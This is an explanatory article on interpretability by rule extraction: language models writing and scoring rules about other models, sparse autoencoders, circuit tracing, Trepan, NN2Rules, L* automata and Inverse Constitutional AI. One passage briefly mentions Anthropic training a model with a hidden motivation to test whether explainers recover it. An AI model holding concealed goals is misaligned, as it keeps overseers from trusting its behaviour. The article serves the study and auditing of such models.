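# Using one model to explain another model's behaviour as rules

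## What does it mean for one model to explain another by rules?

A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote for each case. An engineer can read every one of those numbers and still not know which inputs lead to which outputs. One way to address this is to have a second model study the first. The second model looks at what the network does, and sometimes at the network's intermediate values, and writes a short list of readable rules of the form "when the input has this property, the network does that". Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s, when the rules were often decision trees. Today the second model is often a large language model, which writes the rules in English.

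Suppose a news site uses a neural network to approve or reject readers' comments. This network is the target model, the one whose behaviour needs explaining. A second model, the explainer, reads a few thousand comments together with the target's decisions and writes a rule: "It rejects comments that insult a person." The explainer might add that the target also rejects advertisements, and that it approves an insult when the writer is plainly joking. The full set of rules is a rule summary.

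Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, did something close to this with data from Reddit, where discussion communities have their own moderators. They trained one classifier per community to predict which comments would be removed, using comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 mixed with ordinary ones. The classifiers can also score a short phrase by itself, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it points to removal. These scores were much more specific than the communities' published rules, such as "Be civil". "Russian" scored 0.96 in the politics community, against an average of 0.56 across communities, because users there were accusing one another of being Russian spies. "Fucked up" scored 0.51 in politics and 0.93 in history. A reader could apply the rule about insulting a person to "Russian" only if they already knew that the word was an insult in that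 forum in that year.

Strictly, Kim and colleagues explained the moderators' decisions. Their classifiers scored 0.80 on F1, a common measure of classification where 1 is perfect, and an ordinary neural network scored 0.81, but both scores measure agreement with the moderators. Two classifiers can agree with the moderators equally often and still go wrong on different comments. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement with the right answer, from fidelity, which is agreement with the model under study. An explanation of a model needs fidelity, including on the comments that the model gets wrong.

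### Three jobs

Someone has to use a rule to find out whether it is any good. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) divided this work among an explainer, a simulator and a judge, an arrangement that many later projects have copied. It studied individual neurons (single computing units) in GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model. The explainer, the much larger GPT-4, read passages marked with how active a neuron was on each word and wrote a short description of what activated it. GPT-4 was also the simulator, which used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each word of an unmarked passage. The judge scored the predictions against the real activity, mostly by a formula, the correlation between the two sets of numbers.

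In the comment example, the explainer writes the rule about insults. The simulator reads the rule and a hundred new comments, and marks each comment "approve" or "reject". The judge counts how often the marks match the target's decisions. The simulator can be a person. An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets a simulator predict the target.

One model may fill several of these roles, as GPT-4 did. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), the target is its own explainer. A language model describes how it will behave, and a simulator predicts its behaviour from the description. Papers also use different names for the same role. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls its simulator a "judge". This language model receives a question, the target's answer and a follow-up question, and predicts the target's next answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

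If the same model is both explainer and simulator, it may interpret a word in the same unusual way in both roles, and a rule that would mislead a person could still score well. Bills and colleagues had a related worry that descriptions might carry information in a form no human could follow. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues checked that people also preferred the descriptions that scored well.

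### What the explainer can see

The explainer in the comment example had input-output access, meaning that it was given each comment and the resulting decision. This access is stronger if the explainer can also submit its own comments instead of having only a log. It can then change "idiot" to "plumber" in a rejected comment and check whether the decision flips. With a fixed log, it can make this comparison only if both versions happen to have been posted.

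Activation access goes further and exposes the network's intermediate calculations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each performing one stage of the computation. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer while the network processes a particular input.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads the list it receives, computes something from it and adds the result to the list instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token's list and the outputs of all earlier layers, and compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer passes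 information through it. If the comment-moderating network is a transformer, an early layer might add to the stream a signal that a phrase is scornful, and a later layer might use that signal to push the decision towards rejection.

Nobody can read this off the raw numbers, because one activation mixes many things together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that pulls them apart by learning to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a very large set, where each feature is a direction in the space of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a feature that responds to idioms, such as "hit the nail on the head". Researchers do not tell the autoencoder what to look for, so the features have no names, and a person or a model has to read the passages where a feature is active and guess what they have in common. In November 2026, two groups reported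 that single neurons are more readable than most of the field had assumed, and argued that sparse autoencoders are often unnecessary (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*; Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). Other researchers do without features and train a language model, called an activation explainer, to take in an activation and describe it in words.

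Access to the target model's activations can distinguish cases that lead to the same decision. For example, if the target approves a nasty comment, it may have failed to detect the insult, or it may have detected the insult but approved the comment anyway because the author has a paid account. The activations may differ between these two cases.

Whatever information the explainer has about the target, it can try to explain one decision or all of them. "It rejected this comment because of the word 'idiot'" explains a single case, which Guidotti and colleagues call an outcome explanation. "It rejects comments that insult a person" is a model explanation, which covers every comment the target receives. Explanations of single cases do not simply combine into a general rule. The word "idiot" may decide one comment and have no effect in "I felt like an idiot". Kim and colleagues did not use LIME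 and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation tools, partly because those tools explain particular instances and the aim was to characterise a whole community's moderation.

### Why the rules are loose

The classic rule in this field is an if-then statement with sharp conditions, such as "if the comment contains a word from this list and has more than three exclamation marks, reject it." Any two people who apply it will get the same result. The condition "insults a person" is less precise, partly because its wording is open to interpretation. One of the example comments in Kim and colleagues' paper is "You asked a stupid question", and sensible readers will disagree about whether that insults a person or only a question.

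Some of the differences are systematic. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, 2022) gave the same comments to three pools of American raters, who were African American, LGBTQ or neither. They found that a rater's identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled identity-related comments. They also cite earlier findings that Perspective, a widely available toxicity detector, tended to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English and rated harmless tweets by drag queens more toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. The rule "It rejects toxic comments" would poorly predict how such a target behaves, even though its makers built it to detect toxicity.

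So a loose rule's score partly measures how well its reader applies it. The Reddit data give some idea of how well a reader can predict decisions from a general rule. Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT the official rules of a fantasy football community and had it predict removals. It reached an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.82 for a network trained on the community's past decisions. Averaged over all communities, the official rules did not improve ChatGPT's predictions.

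Loose rules also tolerate exceptions. Most people would accept "it rejects insults" as a description of a target that rejects nine insults in ten. But the exceptions may follow a pattern. If every insult that gets through is in Spanish, "it rejects insults in English" is the better rule, and the first rule would have falsely reassured a Spanish-speaking moderator. Guidotti and colleagues remark that people can learn more from the exceptions than from the explanation itself, but that hardly anyone examines them.

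Most of all, a loose rule leaves out nearly everything the network computes. Some of this loss can be measured. When Kim and colleagues restricted their classifiers to windows of three words, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.69, which is roughly how much performance is lost by writing down a community's habits as a table of short phrases. Atkinson and Feucht report a harsher criticism from other researchers, that many of the best-scoring descriptions of neurons are extremely vague and a programming language might work better than English. That might be true for a neuron that responds to full stops, but nobody knows how to write "insults a person" as a program, which is a large part of why people train networks to moderate comments.

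The stricter alternative is to trace the mechanism, the chain of steps inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, which completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The rule "given a city, it names the capital of that city's state" describes this behaviour whether the network works out the answer or has memorised it. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which led to "Austin", and that a memorised shortcut ran alongside this path. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

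Tracing gives much stronger evidence than a good match between predictions and outputs, but it takes a lot of work. Each trace covers one prompt, the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even the successful traces captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Tracing is getting easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace directly through neurons, without learned features, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. But a trace of how the model handled one comment is little help to a moderator who wants to know how it will handle the next ten thousand.

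### A summary without an answer sheet

This kind of prediction is the first thing people want from rules. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This rule is a silly policy but, if accurate, an excellent explanation, because anyone who reads it can predict that the chatbot will refuse a question about bath bombs and may answer a dangerous one that avoids the word.

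Rules are also useful for audits because they let people foresee what a model will do. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to a London medical school in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no data on ethnicity, but it discriminated against ethnic minorities through their surnames and places of birth. A readable rule showing how the program used this information would have exposed the discrimination early.

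There are also too many neurons and features for one person to label by hand. GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI published a description of each. The Gemma Scope autoencoders contain more than 30 million features, many of them overlapping, and a person who labelled one a minute during ordinary working hours would need about 250 years to finish. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the coverage to every layer of a family of larger models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* addresses the same problem by using language models to label the features and score the labels.

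All of this depends on the rules being right, but nobody ever wrote down the target's rules, so there is nothing to check them against. Running the target only shows what it does with a particular comment. For example, "It rejects comments that insult a person" and "it rejects comments that put 'you' next to a harsh adjective" will score almost the same on a test set where nearly every insult has the second form. A comment such as "my brother-in-law is a moron" would distinguish the two rules, but only if someone thinks to try it. OpenAI similarly warns that even its high-scoring descriptions of neurons are "simply describing a correlation" and may fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

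A capable simulator may predict the target's decisions well without using the rule at all, because it has already learned from its training data what moderators tend to dislike. Its accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily show that the rule explains those decisions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language-model simulators in many cases made the same predictions with or without an explanation.

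Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can directly check even a description of a single activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Anthropic instead has another copy of the model rebuild the activation from the description alone, and counts a close rebuild as a sign of a good description. This test is indirect, and descriptions with false details can pass it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example involving a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot. The description of an activation from that couplet quotes a line about wearing a white jacket, which the couplet does not contain. Researchers call this confabulation. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the couplet, but a false statement about what the model suspects or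 intends is far harder to catch, because there is no text to check it against.

Researchers can test an explainer by training a target model to follow a rule they chose and then checking whether the explainer recovers it. Anthropic did this with a model it had given a hidden motivation. The known rule is ground truth only for the model trained to follow it.

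## How were rules extracted from neural networks before language models?

In the early 1990s, the networks researchers wanted to explain were small, and their inputs usually had names, such as a patient's age or cholesterol level. Rules could use those names directly, so the hard part was finding the rules. Decompositional methods translate each unit and its weights into a rule, then combine the rules. Pedagogical methods ignore the network's internals, run it on many inputs and train a readable model, called a surrogate, to copy its outputs. A few methods, called eclectic, combine the two approaches.

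### Translating units into rules

A unit in a network of that period multiplied each of its inputs by a weight, added up the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) treated every unit as either fully on or fully off, so each one could be read as a logical statement about the units that feed it. Extracting the rules then meant searching for the combinations of inputs that push the total over the threshold.

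Take a unit in the comment-moderating network with four yes-or-no inputs. Three of them have a weight of +2: the comment contains "you", a harsh adjective or an exclamation mark. The fourth, a smiley, has a weight of −2, and the threshold is 3. Without a smiley, any two of the other signs give a total of 4 and the unit switches on. With a smiley it needs all three (6 − 2 = 4). Written out in full, that takes four rules:

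- "you", a harsh adjective and no smiley
- "you", an exclamation mark and no smiley
- a harsh adjective, an exclamation mark and no smiley
- "you", a harsh adjective and an exclamation mark

One M-of-N rule, here 3-of-4, can replace them all. The unit is on when at least three of these four conditions hold: the word "you", a harsh adjective, an exclamation mark, and no smiley. The number of combinations a rule replaces grows quickly with its size, and a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252.

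Towell and Shavlik noticed the pattern in the output of an older method that searched the subsets of a unit's links. The number of subsets doubles with every extra link, so they had to cap the search, and it still produced about 300 rules for each of two molecular biology problems. Their own method, MofN, groups links with similar weights, gives every link in a group the average weight, drops groups that make no difference and retrains the thresholds. It then writes one rule per unit, so the rules describe a slightly different network from the one originally trained.

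MofN also had the advantage of named units, because Towell and Shavlik had built their networks from existing expert rules. They assumed that training left the units' meanings roughly intact. In an ordinary network, the hidden units (those between input and output) have no names, so a rule like "if unit 7 and not unit 12, reject" explains very little. Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, substitutes the rules for lower units into the rules for higher ones until only the original inputs remain. Iqbal concedes that the result is as incomprehensible as the network before a program simplifies it.

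### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented Trepan, a pedagogical algorithm. It produces a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests in which each path from the top to a final decision can be read as a rule. Trepan only needs to run the network, so it would also work on any other opaque classifier.

It begins by running the network on its own training examples and replacing their original labels with the network's answers. From then on the tree is learning to copy the network, mistakes included. The tree starts as a single node, and Trepan repeatedly picks a node to split, choosing the one with the highest value of

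f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that reach node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree matches the network. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and matches on half scores 0.05, so Trepan splits the smaller node first.

Ordinary tree learners run out of data as the tree gets deeper, because every split divides the examples. Splitting 300 patients evenly at four levels leaves about 19 per node. Trepan avoids this by generating artificial patients. It collects the tests on the path to the node, draws a random value for each input from the range in the training data, makes sure the artificial case passes those tests, and runs the network on it. In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial, to choose each split.

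To choose the split, Trepan finds the single test that best separates the network's answers and then tries to grow it into an M-of-N condition. It can add a test and either keep M the same, which turns "2 of {a, b}" into "2 of {a, b, c}", or raise M by one, which gives "3 of {a, b, c}". A node stays a leaf when enough queries make it likely that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same answer. The tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes to keep the tree readable.

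The table compares Trepan's trees with those of C4.5, a standard tree learner trained directly on the data. The first three columns give accuracy, and the last gives fidelity to the network.

| Data | Network | Trepan | C4.5 | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
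| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

On the protein-coding data, Trepan's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and C4.5's averaged 155. On the promoter data, however, Trepan's tree agreed with the correct answer more often than it agreed with the network, which is odd because the tree was meant to describe the network.

Iqbal objects that this is a second round of training, and that one might as well learn the tree from the original data. The objection is fair if the goal is a readable classifier, although Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets. It is weaker for someone who wants to know what a network already in use is doing.

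The invented patients are a more serious problem because Trepan can give them combinations of age, blood pressure and symptoms that no real patient has. It draws each input independently of the others, except that the patient must satisfy the tests on the path to the node being split. A split may therefore reflect the network's predictions for unrealistic patients.

### Better samples

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved the sampling. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which means describing the data as several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread. One cloud might cover older patients with high cholesterol, so the invented cases keep some of the connections between inputs. To split a node, the algorithm picks a cloud j with a probability proportional to

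φ_j × ∏_i [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)]

and then draws a case from the part of that cloud that the node covers. In the formula φ_j is the cloud's share of the data, μ_ji and σ_ji are its centre and spread on input i, s_i and t_i are the limits that the path places on that input, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product is simply how much of the cloud lies within the limits. An older method, born-again trees, drew cases from everywhere and threw away those that didn't fit, which left it with few cases deep in the tree.

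Bastani and colleagues proved that with enough samples their tree converges on the one the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. This theorem establishes stability but does not limit how far that ideal tree can be from the target.

The trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree learner, on all 12 of the additional benchmarks, though the margins were often small. For a neural network on breast-cancer data, the tree's F1 score against the network's answers was 0.956, compared with 0.949 for CART. The gap was larger for a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) on prostate-cancer data, where the scores were 0.900 and 0.818.

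They also compared 31-node trees with rule lists, which are long chains of "if, else if", and decision sets, which are collections of separate if-then rules. The trees had substantially higher fidelity on both main tasks, predicting diabetes risk and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The comparison was slightly uneven because the other two methods needed their inputs cut into bins, which turned the cart's 4 inputs into 28. The decision-set program could not handle the diabetes data, which had 384 inputs. In a test with 46 graduate students, 91% correctly worked out from the tree what mattered for patients on arthritis medication, against 65% with the rule list. People lose track of the fact that a line in a rule list applies only if no line above it does.

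The diabetes tree showed that the target forest classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might already have started preventive treatment. If so, a clinic that used the model to decide who needs prevention would have excluded the people who were benefiting from it. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential inputs, so a simple ranking of inputs would have missed the problem.

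Small trees leave out some of a model's behaviour, however. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted ten trees from models that predict students' grades, and gender appeared in seven of them. For the other three models, the average prediction still differed between male and female students by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model is unbiased just because its tree omits gender.

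The cart-pole results in the same paper show that a surrogate can have fairly high fidelity and still get wrong the moves that keep the pole up. The extracted tree matched the target's moves 86.8% of the time, and a CART tree matched them 83.8% of the time. When Bastani and colleagues let each tree control the cart, the extracted tree earned a reward of 190 and the CART tree earned 35.6, compared with 200 for the target.

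### Exact rules

Decompositional methods address imperfect fidelity by translating the network exactly. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise output the total. Older translations assume that each unit is either on or off, so they don't fit ReLU units. NN2Rules instead divides the inputs into regions where each unit follows a fixed linear formula, and lists those regions and formulas layer by layer.

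Lal and Mithal's example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The total of one hidden unit simplifies to 3 × red + medium + big − 3, where each word stands for 1 if true and 0 if false. The unit outputs 1 if this total is above zero and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 only for a red tomato that is medium or big. The other hidden unit gives the same outputs. The network answers "ripe" when the two outputs add up to at least 1, so the complete rule is "red, and medium or big".

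The resulting rules match the network on every possible input, provided that each input takes one of a few fixed values, so Lal and Mithal cut numerical inputs such as age into three bins. The list of rules can be very long. For a census dataset with nine inputs and a network with only nine hidden units, NN2Rules produced 12,802 rules for the answer "earns over $50,000". Listing every training example with that answer would have taken only 1,793 entries. When Lal and Mithal kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example, 553 remained, with a fidelity of 99.2%, but few people will read that many rules.

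They also measured fidelity on only the cases the network got wrong, which matter most to anyone debugging it. On a dataset about judging cars, a simplified Trepan that invented no new inputs matched the network on 95.1% of all test cases but on only 38.5% of its errors. Because there were only two possible answers, Trepan corrected the rest of the network's errors, which were most of them, instead of reproducing them. The pruned NN2Rules list matched 53.8% of the errors. Both error percentages are rough because the network made few errors on this dataset.

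### Automata from recurrent networks

Trees need a fixed set of inputs, so they don't suit text, which varies in length. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Its natural readable counterpart is a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states, each marked "accept" or "reject", where each symbol moves you from one state to another.

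*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a "teacher" that can respond to two kinds of query. A membership query submits a string, which the teacher accepts or rejects. An equivalence query submits a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

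Suppose the network accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string, which the network accepts, and tries each one-symbol extension. The network accepts "0", so L* provisionally treats it as the same state as the empty string. The network rejects "1", so "1" needs a new state. L* then extends "1". The network rejects "10", as it did "1", and accepts "11", as it did the empty string. Every transition now leads to a known state, so L* proposes a two-state automaton and submits it as an equivalence query. If the query returned a counterexample, L* would use its ending as another test for telling states apart and repeat the process.

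Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but an equivalence query concerns infinitely many strings. One of Weiss and colleagues' experiments used a 38-character alphabet, which gives about 6 quadrillion strings of exactly ten characters. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a checker that can only run the model needs, in the worst case, about as many runs as there are possible inputs. Random testing takes fewer runs but is bad at finding errors when the proposed automaton is nearly right.

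Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query using the network's hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with just one, and treat each region as one state of a second, rough automaton. When this automaton and L*'s proposal disagree about a string, they run the network on it. If L*'s proposal was wrong, the string is a counterexample, and if the rough automaton was wrong, they split a region. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out, but they can agree and both be wrong. In one run, the method settled on a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

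The method worked very well on simple languages. It recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, such as "no three 0s in a row". In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on.

Extraction could show that the obvious rule for a network was wrong without finding a better one. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their extraction method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the method did not produce a usable automaton. The last one it proposed had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to chance.

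*A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) calls L* the most widely used algorithm of its kind and notes that people who apply it to real systems approximate equivalence queries by testing.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the approach to transformers. It describes membership queries to a network as trivial and equivalence queries as generally intractable. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a version of L* with a computer-checked proof, but the proof helps only if the teacher's answers are correct.

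To extract rules from a transformer, Agarwal and colleagues rewrite a single attention layer, the part that combines information from different positions in the text, as a recurrent network. They then fit a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers instead of just being allowed or not, to a table of the model's outputs on all strings up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need 125 trillion rows for the three-token strings alone.

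### Images and text

Craven and Shavlik (1999), who invented Trepan, wrote in *Rule Extraction* that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had not made the impact it should have. Deep networks then made extracting rules harder. Hailesilassie (2016) listed 14 algorithms in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, and only one was designed for networks with many layers. He hoped that pedagogical methods would fill the gap, since they don't depend on the number of layers.

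These methods depend on inputs that people can interpret, which the individual pixels of a photograph are not. A tree can test whether pixel 20,417 is brighter than 0.6, and the test may be faithful to the network, but it means nothing to a person. People can read individual words, but what each word contributes depends on the words around it. Trepan's way of generating inputs also fails for images and text. Drawing each pixel independently produces static, and drawing each word independently produces gibberish. A network's response to either reveals little about how it treats real photographs or comments.

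Size is the other obstacle. Dao and Lee (2020) say in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* that decision trees and extracted rules are both hard to scale because they become too complex for deep networks. NN2Rules needed thousands of rules for nine hidden units, while Dao and Lee put ResNet, a well-known image classifier, at around 50 million parameters.

Much of the later work explained only single decisions, for example by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. Researchers have returned to the older ideas as they have found new sources of readable conditions. A language model can write a condition such as "insults a person" in words, so a pedagogical method no longer needs a named input for it. Sparse autoencoders similarly supply decompositional methods with features that people can often recognise.

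Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used such features to write symbolic rules for the attention layers of GPT-2 small. Their basic rule has the form "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", which means that if a Canadian city appeared earlier and the current word is "speaks", the model is more likely to produce "English". They used the layer's weights to compute which pairs of features raise or lower a given output feature, much as Towell and Shavlik worked from the weights of a unit.

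About 100 of these rules per feature described most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it used only each feature's strongest activations and cases where the feature was inactive. A hundred rules per feature is also a lot to read when the model has thousands of features.

Some of the rules found in the weights suppress a feature. For example, "Montreal ... speaks" makes "English" less likely. Friedman and colleagues found suppressing rules for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. Someone who reads only the passages where a feature is active will probably miss these rules, because they keep the feature inactive.

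## How does a language model infer rules from a target's inputs and outputs?

A language model can write conditions that Trepan had no inputs for, but it can also suggest a plausible rule that is wrong, and it will word that rule just as fluently as a correct one. Most methods therefore use some version of this loop:

1. Run the target on a set of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Show some of the results to a language model and ask for candidate rules.
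3. Use each candidate to predict the target's outputs on other inputs, either held back from the explainer or written for the test.
4. Keep the candidates that predict well, and revise or drop the rest.

Suppose an engineer has 300 comments and the news site's moderation network. In the first round, the explainer reads 100 comments with the target's decisions and proposes three possible rules: the target rejects insults to a person, it rejects swearing, or it rejects anything hostile. A simulator applies each rule to the next 100 comments. The insult rule matches 84 decisions, the hostility rule 77 and the swearing rule 70. The engineer keeps the insult rule and looks at its 16 misses. The target rejected an advertisement in seven of them and approved an insult in the other nine. Most of these insults read like banter between friends.

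In the second round, the explainer adds advertisements to the rule and proposes that the target approves an insult when the writer is joking. But nearly all the joking comments also contain a laughing emoji, so either the joke or the emoji could explain the approvals. The explainer writes 20 new comments, ten joking insults without the emoji and ten serious insults with it. The target rejects eight of the jokes and approves nine of the serious insults. The rule becomes "It rejects advertisements and insults to a person, unless the insult comes with a laughing emoji", and it matches the target's decisions on 93 of the last hundred comments. The engineer needs the last hundred for this test because the explainer revised the rule to fit the second hundred, so it would match those well even if it failed on new comments.

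### Writing text to test an explanation

*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Summarize and Score, a method that writes its own test inputs. It explains any function that takes text and returns a number, such as a single neuron in a language model, or the comment moderator if its output is a probability of rejection.

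In the summarizing step, the method cuts a body of text into three-word phrases and runs the function on each one. It then picks 30 phrases at random from the 50 with the highest outputs, so that the explanation does not depend too much on the top few. A helper model (GPT-3 in the original experiments) reads the 30 phrases and writes five candidate explanations. For the moderator, the phrases might include "such an idiot", and one candidate might be "insults".

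To score a candidate, the helper writes 20 new sentences, ten that fit the explanation and ten that are unrelated to it. The method runs the function f on all of them and computes

score = (average of f on related text − average of f on unrelated text) / σ_f

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the function's output on the original body of text. If the moderator averages 0.7 on the insulting sentences and 0.1 on the others, and σ_f is 0.2, the score is 3. The method returns the candidate with the highest score. Because the sentences are new, a candidate that picked up on an accident of the 30 phrases, such as "phrases starting with 'such'", should score badly.

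Singh and colleagues tested this on 54 functions with known answers. They gave each function a key phrase, such as "related to math", and designed it so that texts closer in meaning to the phrase produced higher outputs. They judged by hand whether the method's explanation was essentially the same as the key phrase. The table compares the full method with a version that kept a summary without scoring it.

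| Condition | Summarize and Score | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from relevant text | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the outputs | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped most when the ranking of phrases was noisy, because noise pushes some phrases into the top 50 by luck. The scoring step still had clean outputs, though, so this condition was easier than it sounds. Several of the misses were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory". For the key phrase "ungrammatical", the method produced "language", perhaps because three words are too few to show bad grammar. The source text also limits what the method can find. If it contains no mathematics, the helper is unlikely to identify a function that responds to mathematics.

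The score measures whether text that fits the rule gets a high output, but not whether all text with a high output fits the rule. For the moderator, the rule "insults about intelligence" would score about as well as "insults", since the ten sentences used to test it would all be insults too. The method also assumes that one short description is enough, so it might describe a target that rejects both insults and advertisements as rejecting only insults. And because it looks only at the highest outputs, it would miss the emoji exception, which produces low ones.

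### Principles from preferences

Developers train many chatbots on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person or a model preferred. The record does not include the reason. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out to compress such a dataset into a short list of written principles. The name reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write the principles (the constitution) and a model uses them to judge answers. The inverse problem is to find a constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

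agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where p_o is the set of original choices and p_M(c) is the set of choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. This is fidelity, with M as the simulator. The experiments mostly explain people's choices, but the same procedure would work on choices made by a model.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model reads a single comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
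2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to every comparison and votes for one answer or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons or do not help, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top n.

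The testing in steps 4 and 5 mattered most. When Findeis and colleagues removed it, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

Ordinary human choices make a poor test of a constitution, because a model like GPT-4o already agrees with most of them. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons of chatbot answers, adding a constitution made almost no difference. Findeis and colleagues therefore flipped every choice, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped choices without a constitution, and with 66% of new ones when given a constitution drawn from only 65 flipped comparisons. The older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a low score can mean that the model applying the principles is weak rather than that the principles are wrong.

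Findeis and colleagues also used the algorithm to look for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 comparisons. Where the principle "prefer the numbered list" was relevant, it matched 73% of the choices in AlpacaEval and 62% in Chatbot Arena, a large collection of votes by chatbot users. A preference for overly long answers matched 57% in Chatbot Arena. These are only correlations. People may have chosen answers with numbered lists because those answers were also more thorough. Findeis and colleagues warn that several different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well.

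In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found that many of the principles were far too specific. One was that the judge should favour the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The original algorithm filters principles but never rewrites them, so it cannot fix a poor set of candidates. Henneking and Beger asked for more general principles and kept the one nearest the centre of each group instead of a random one. In a further version, they first grouped comparisons by how the preferred answer differed from the other (in content, style or sentiment), then asked for principles that explain three similar comparisons at once.

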